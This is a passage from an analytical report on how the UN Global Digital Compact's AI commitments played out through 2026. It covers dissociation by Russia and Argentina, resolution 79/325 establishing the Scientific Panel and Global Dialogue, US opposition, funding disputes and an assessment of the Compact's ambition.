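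Dissociation has its practical effect in later negotiations. UN diplomats like to reuse wording that states have already accepted, because it saves them from arguing about it again. A state that has dissociated can answer that it never accepted the wording. Vershinin said that the disputed provisions could not pass automatically into other UN documents. Russia appears to have resisted such reuse during the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, an earlier UN process on digital policy. In a marked-up draft published by UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, edits that seem to be Russia's replace "Reaffirming" the Pact and the Compact with "Taking note" of them, which does not imply endorsement.

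Dissociation does not appear to shut a state out of the Panel or the Dialogue, and no rule or UN statement to the contrary has surfaced. Both bodies come from a resolution of the whole Assembly, and nothing in paragraph 56 makes participation depend on accepting the Compact. All member states could also negotiate the terms of reference. Russia and Argentina could therefore help design the two bodies, send delegates to the Dialogue and argue against either body from inside. The greater risk for Argentina was choosing to stay away, and La Nación warned against leaving "the chair empty" in global discussions.

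### What the supporters said about AI

China was the most enthusiastic of the large powers. On 7 October its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the Pact and the Compact had sent "a clear political signal" on governing AI. He wanted the UN to keep the "leading role", with universally recognised rules and standards, and warned against letting a "small circle or small block" monopolise the field. His position goes beyond the Compact, in which states call the UN's role "important" but do not promise to write common rules.

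The United States read the same provisions much more narrowly. Its delegate was "proud to have supported" the Compact but cautioned against duplication on AI. He said nothing in the Compact mandated a new UN office on AI, and that the United States "does not support such a concept". The Biden administration was still in office, and the United States did not turn against UN work on AI altogether until months later.

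Britain saw the AI commitments as a chance to confirm the UN's contribution to a "wider international landscape", and said that UN bodies should complement work done elsewhere. Switzerland insisted that the Panel and the Dialogue build on existing forums. So several of the Compact's supporters shared the worry about duplication in Russia's amendment, at least on AI.

Supporters also disagreed with Russia about who should take part. Russia thought the Compact gave non-governmental groups too large a role. The European Union said that human rights and the participation of these groups must be "meaningfully embedded" in the Panel and the Dialogue. Australia regretted that the Compact had not done more to recognise them, and wanted AI governance to be "expert-led".

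No joint G77 statement on the AI provisions at adoption has been found. Uganda chaired the group, and its prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, spoke at the summit. According to the UN's summary, she linked Uganda's commitment to the Compact with an "Annual" dialogue on AI governance under UN auspices. That wording is closer to the zero draft than to the adopted text.

Cuba, a member of the G77, went into more detail, saying that the Compact had opened an "essential dimension" for the UN on AI. It urged Yang to work towards setting up the Panel and wanted the Secretary-General to present concrete proposals for a global AI fund "without delay". The European Union had told the same meeting that it looked forward to proposals for voluntary financing, and that a fund was "only one potential option". Paragraph 63 allows both readings, and two weeks after adoption the funding dispute that negotiators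 had put off was already resuming.

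## What became of the AI commitments by December 2026, and how ambitious they were

The funding dispute did not delay the Panel or the Dialogue. The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the separate negotiation on how the two bodies would work. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the first consultation took place on 17 January 2025. The ambassadors issued a zero draft on 19 March and a fourth revision on 17 July. The Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August, as resolution 79/325.

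### The two bodies under resolution 79/325

Under the resolution, the Panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel writes one report a year that summarises existing research without prescribing policy, and can also issue briefs on particular themes.

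In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke, who had represented the G77 bloc of developing countries in UN talks on AI, described the dispute over the Panel's independence. He said developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the adopted text, the Secretary-General must give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", a phrase that was not in the fourth revision. This looks like a concession to the G77, but the Secretary-General still draws up the list.

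The Dialogue takes place once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN meeting. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. In this second negotiation, states restored several features that the Compact's drafters had removed in 2024.

| Feature removed in 2024 | In resolution 79/325 |
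|---|---|
| Schedule for the Panel's reports | Restored: one report a year |
| Panel's duty to give early warning | Not restored, though it may publish thematic briefs |
| Panel's work on common definitions and assessment methods | Not restored |
| Annual Dialogue with a list of subjects | Restored |
| Link between the Panel and the Dialogue | Restored and strengthened: the Panel must present its report there |
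| Compatible safety standards | Only the compatibility of "governance approaches", as a subject for discussion |
| Fund for AI | Not restored |

Costa Rica and Spain had wanted the process to produce more than a summary. Their third revision provided for talks on an Assembly resolution on AI governance, an idea that CADE described as a contentious point in the negotiations. The fourth replaced the proposed resolution with a negotiated declaration, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported. The adopted text only asks the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations and agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

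### American opposition

The United States let resolution 79/325, the AI text, pass without calling for a vote. On the same morning, it called for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only state to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

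The United States had hardened its position by 12 February 2026, when the list of 40 experts reached the Assembly. Its delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

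The US charge of overreach would apply to almost any UN body on AI, although the delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which might leave room for a redesigned one. American officials have since made the point more generally. In June, *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected efforts to create a global framework and was promoting partnerships among free-market economies instead. In 2024, the US had mostly complained about duplication.

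The Panel includes Americans despite the vote. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two of the experts under the United States and one under Russia, which had dissociated itself from the Compact.

### The first report and the first Dialogue

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, with Guterres attending in New York. Members first gathered in person in Madrid in April, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, so the March meeting was presumably held at least partly online.

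The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the report's central problem: governments need evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait for conclusive findings they may miss the chance to prevent harm. The Panel's Co-Chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

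The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting and published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Protecting children from AI harms was a recurring theme, Joris de Mooij wrote in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Co-Chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

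The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 the Assembly's new President, Khalilur Rahman, named Ambassadors Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis as its Co-Chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must get governments to agree on the "common understandings" as well as hold a meeting.

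### Money and the November vote

States had asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building. No Assembly decision on such options or on creating a fund has surfaced. Resolution 79/325 does not address the question. It asks the Secretary-General to support the two bodies "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for example to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. The computing power and training that the G77 had asked for would need separate funding.

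Funding came up again in November 2026, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on the UN's role in non-military AI and on support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Zambia, which had helped write the Compact, abstained. Its delegate said that poorer countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

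*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) probably oversimplifies the vote by presenting it as a deep split over who should make rules for AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against the draft, but so did Japan, Switzerland and Norway. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence another UN digital process before the substantive discussions had begun. Many of the opponents had welcomed the Panel's members nine months earlier, so their votes are not evidence that they had turned against the two bodies. No report of a vote by the full Assembly on the draft had surfaced by early December.

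### What is settled about the 2027 review

The Assembly will hold a high-level review of the whole Compact at its eighty-second session. De Mooij, again writing for the Center on International Cooperation, gives the date as September 2027 in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The "common understandings" from the second Dialogue are to inform the review.

At the review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 sets no end date for either body, so both would presumably continue if states took no decision. The Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, well after the review. States have not decided what form the common understandings will take or how much weight they will have.

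### Measured against the Advisory Body's report

In 2024 people could judge only the Compact's text. From August 2025 they could also judge the rules of the two bodies, and from July 2026 the bodies' work. Later verdicts are therefore mostly about this follow-up, and any praise in them does not necessarily extend to the Compact itself.

One comparison was possible from the start. The High-level Advisory Body on AI published "Governing AI for Humanity" three days before the Compact's adoption. It made seven recommendations:

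- an international scientific panel;
- a policy dialogue twice a year;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network for building capacity;
- a global fund for AI;
- a global framework for AI data;
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

States promised the first two in the Compact. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the Panel resulted directly from the Body's recommendation. But the co-facilitators had already proposed a panel in the zero draft, more than five months before the Body's final report, so any influence on that proposal must have come from the Body's earlier work.

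On the other five recommendations, states promised less than the experts advised. They asked standards organisations to cooperate, relied largely on existing programmes for capacity-building, and replaced the proposed fund with a request for options. Objective 5 does not set up the recommended data framework or AI office. The Body also wanted the panel to issue extra reports when new risks emerged. Resolution 79/325 allows the Panel to do this through its thematic briefs but does not require it.

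The experts' advice on binding rules was not much bolder than the Compact. They did not recommend an international AI agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, and wrote only that states might need to consider one if the risks became more serious. The Compact fell short of their advice mainly on money and permanent staff.

### Duties on developers, limits and enforcement

The 2024 civil society brief asked companies to give up AI tools incompatible with human rights, but the Compact has no such commitment, and its main request to AI developers is voluntary. The Compact also does not prohibit any kind of system or set a level of danger at which a developer must stop or ask permission.

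A General Assembly resolution could not have bound companies, but states could have promised in the Compact to regulate them through national law, as they promised other things. The legal weakness of resolutions therefore explains only part of the omission, and politics explains more. The United States had accepted the Compact in 2024 on a narrow reading, and by 2026 it was calling even a panel that summarises research an overreach. With stronger duties, the Compact would very likely have lost US support, and probably that of other states.

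That is a good defence of the negotiators, but the omission matters no less, and later events have made it look more serious. The Panel warned in its first report that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Guterres was still asking for limits on AI in Geneva, almost two years after the Compact. IISD lists "red lines" among the four priorities in his speech, while *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (杨, 2026) lists human rights instead, so he may have meant limits that protect rights.

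The criticism about enforcement is partly about the forum. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, points out that the Dialogue cannot produce binding results and that its summaries carry less political weight because governments do not negotiate them. In April 2024, Costa Rica asked where the decisions that the two bodies were meant to inform would be made. A year later it helped draft one possible answer, the Assembly resolution on AI governance, but states did not accept it, and the question is still open.

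### Military AI, money and human rights

States did not narrow the military exclusion that Kiki Fong Lim had questioned. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that in June 2025 Costa Rica and Spain explicitly limited the draft's scope to non-military AI. The exclusion probably made agreement easier, but it also removes some of the most dangerous uses of AI from the Panel's work. The three scholars in EJIL: Talk! found that states said very little in Geneva about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

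The criticism about money has held up best. In November 2026, Zambia complained about the cost of taking part in a meeting, a much smaller need than the computing power and data sets in the Compact. A defender could fairly say that states never promised to pay, but the lack of such a promise is what the critics object to.

The evidence on human rights is more mixed. In the Compact, states commit to respecting human rights law, though in less detail than civil society groups had wanted, and in resolution 79/325 they made human rights and human oversight subjects for the Dialogue. Both texts are general. The harder problem is that governments disagree about how much human rights should matter in AI governance. The EJIL: Talk! analysis found no mention of them in the statements by the G77, Japan or Türkiye to the first Dialogue, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to them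 explicitly. It concluded that access to AI technology was a more likely basis for agreement. If that is right, stronger human rights language in 2024 might have broken the consensus, and the existing language could be lost in the 2027 review.

### Universality, a seat for every country and the deadline

The Compact was new in that UN members agreed to build permanent institutions for governing AI. Defenders often call it the first agreement on governing AI among all UN members, but the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in March and July 2024, both without a vote, and Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. In October 2024, China's ambassador made a more modest claim that is easier to defend, praising the Compact for the political signal it sent on governing AI.

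The argument about participation is stronger. The Advisory Body had found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, a figure that Mills repeats. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the Dialogue as the first time every country has had a seat. Attendance from nearly 170 states supports this, since most of the 118 must have been there. Interest in AI has also grown. Rahman counted 128 delegations that raised it in the General Assembly's 2026 general debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Most of that rise surely comes from the technology itself.

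A seat in the Dialogue does not guarantee influence, however. De Mooij argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, rejects the whole idea of global governance, while China, the other major developer, is open to oversight within the UN. In November 2026, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues still described the UN as a leading force in the field in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. That is a fair description of its role in bringing governments together, but there is no evidence so far that it has changed what AI developers do.

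The last argument is that the Compact set up a process with a deadline and governments met it. The deadline applied only to appointing the co-facilitators during the seventy-ninth session, but states also finished the negotiation before the session ended. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called the resolution a "timely and substantive step" and praised the ambition and design of both bodies.

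Oweke was less impressed, writing in June 2026 that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a "vague" resolution because it was politically expedient. Governments did not specify how the Panel would set its rules of procedure, and in February Britain had to urge the new members to agree on and publish their own. Oweke also doubted that the Panel could stay free of industry influence, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

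The AI Panel has to report every year, which suits a fast-moving technology but leaves much less time for checking than the UN's climate panel has. The climate panel takes six to seven years over each round of reports, partly because governments and outside experts review the drafts at length. The AI Panel's next annual report is expected to inform the New York meeting in May 2027.
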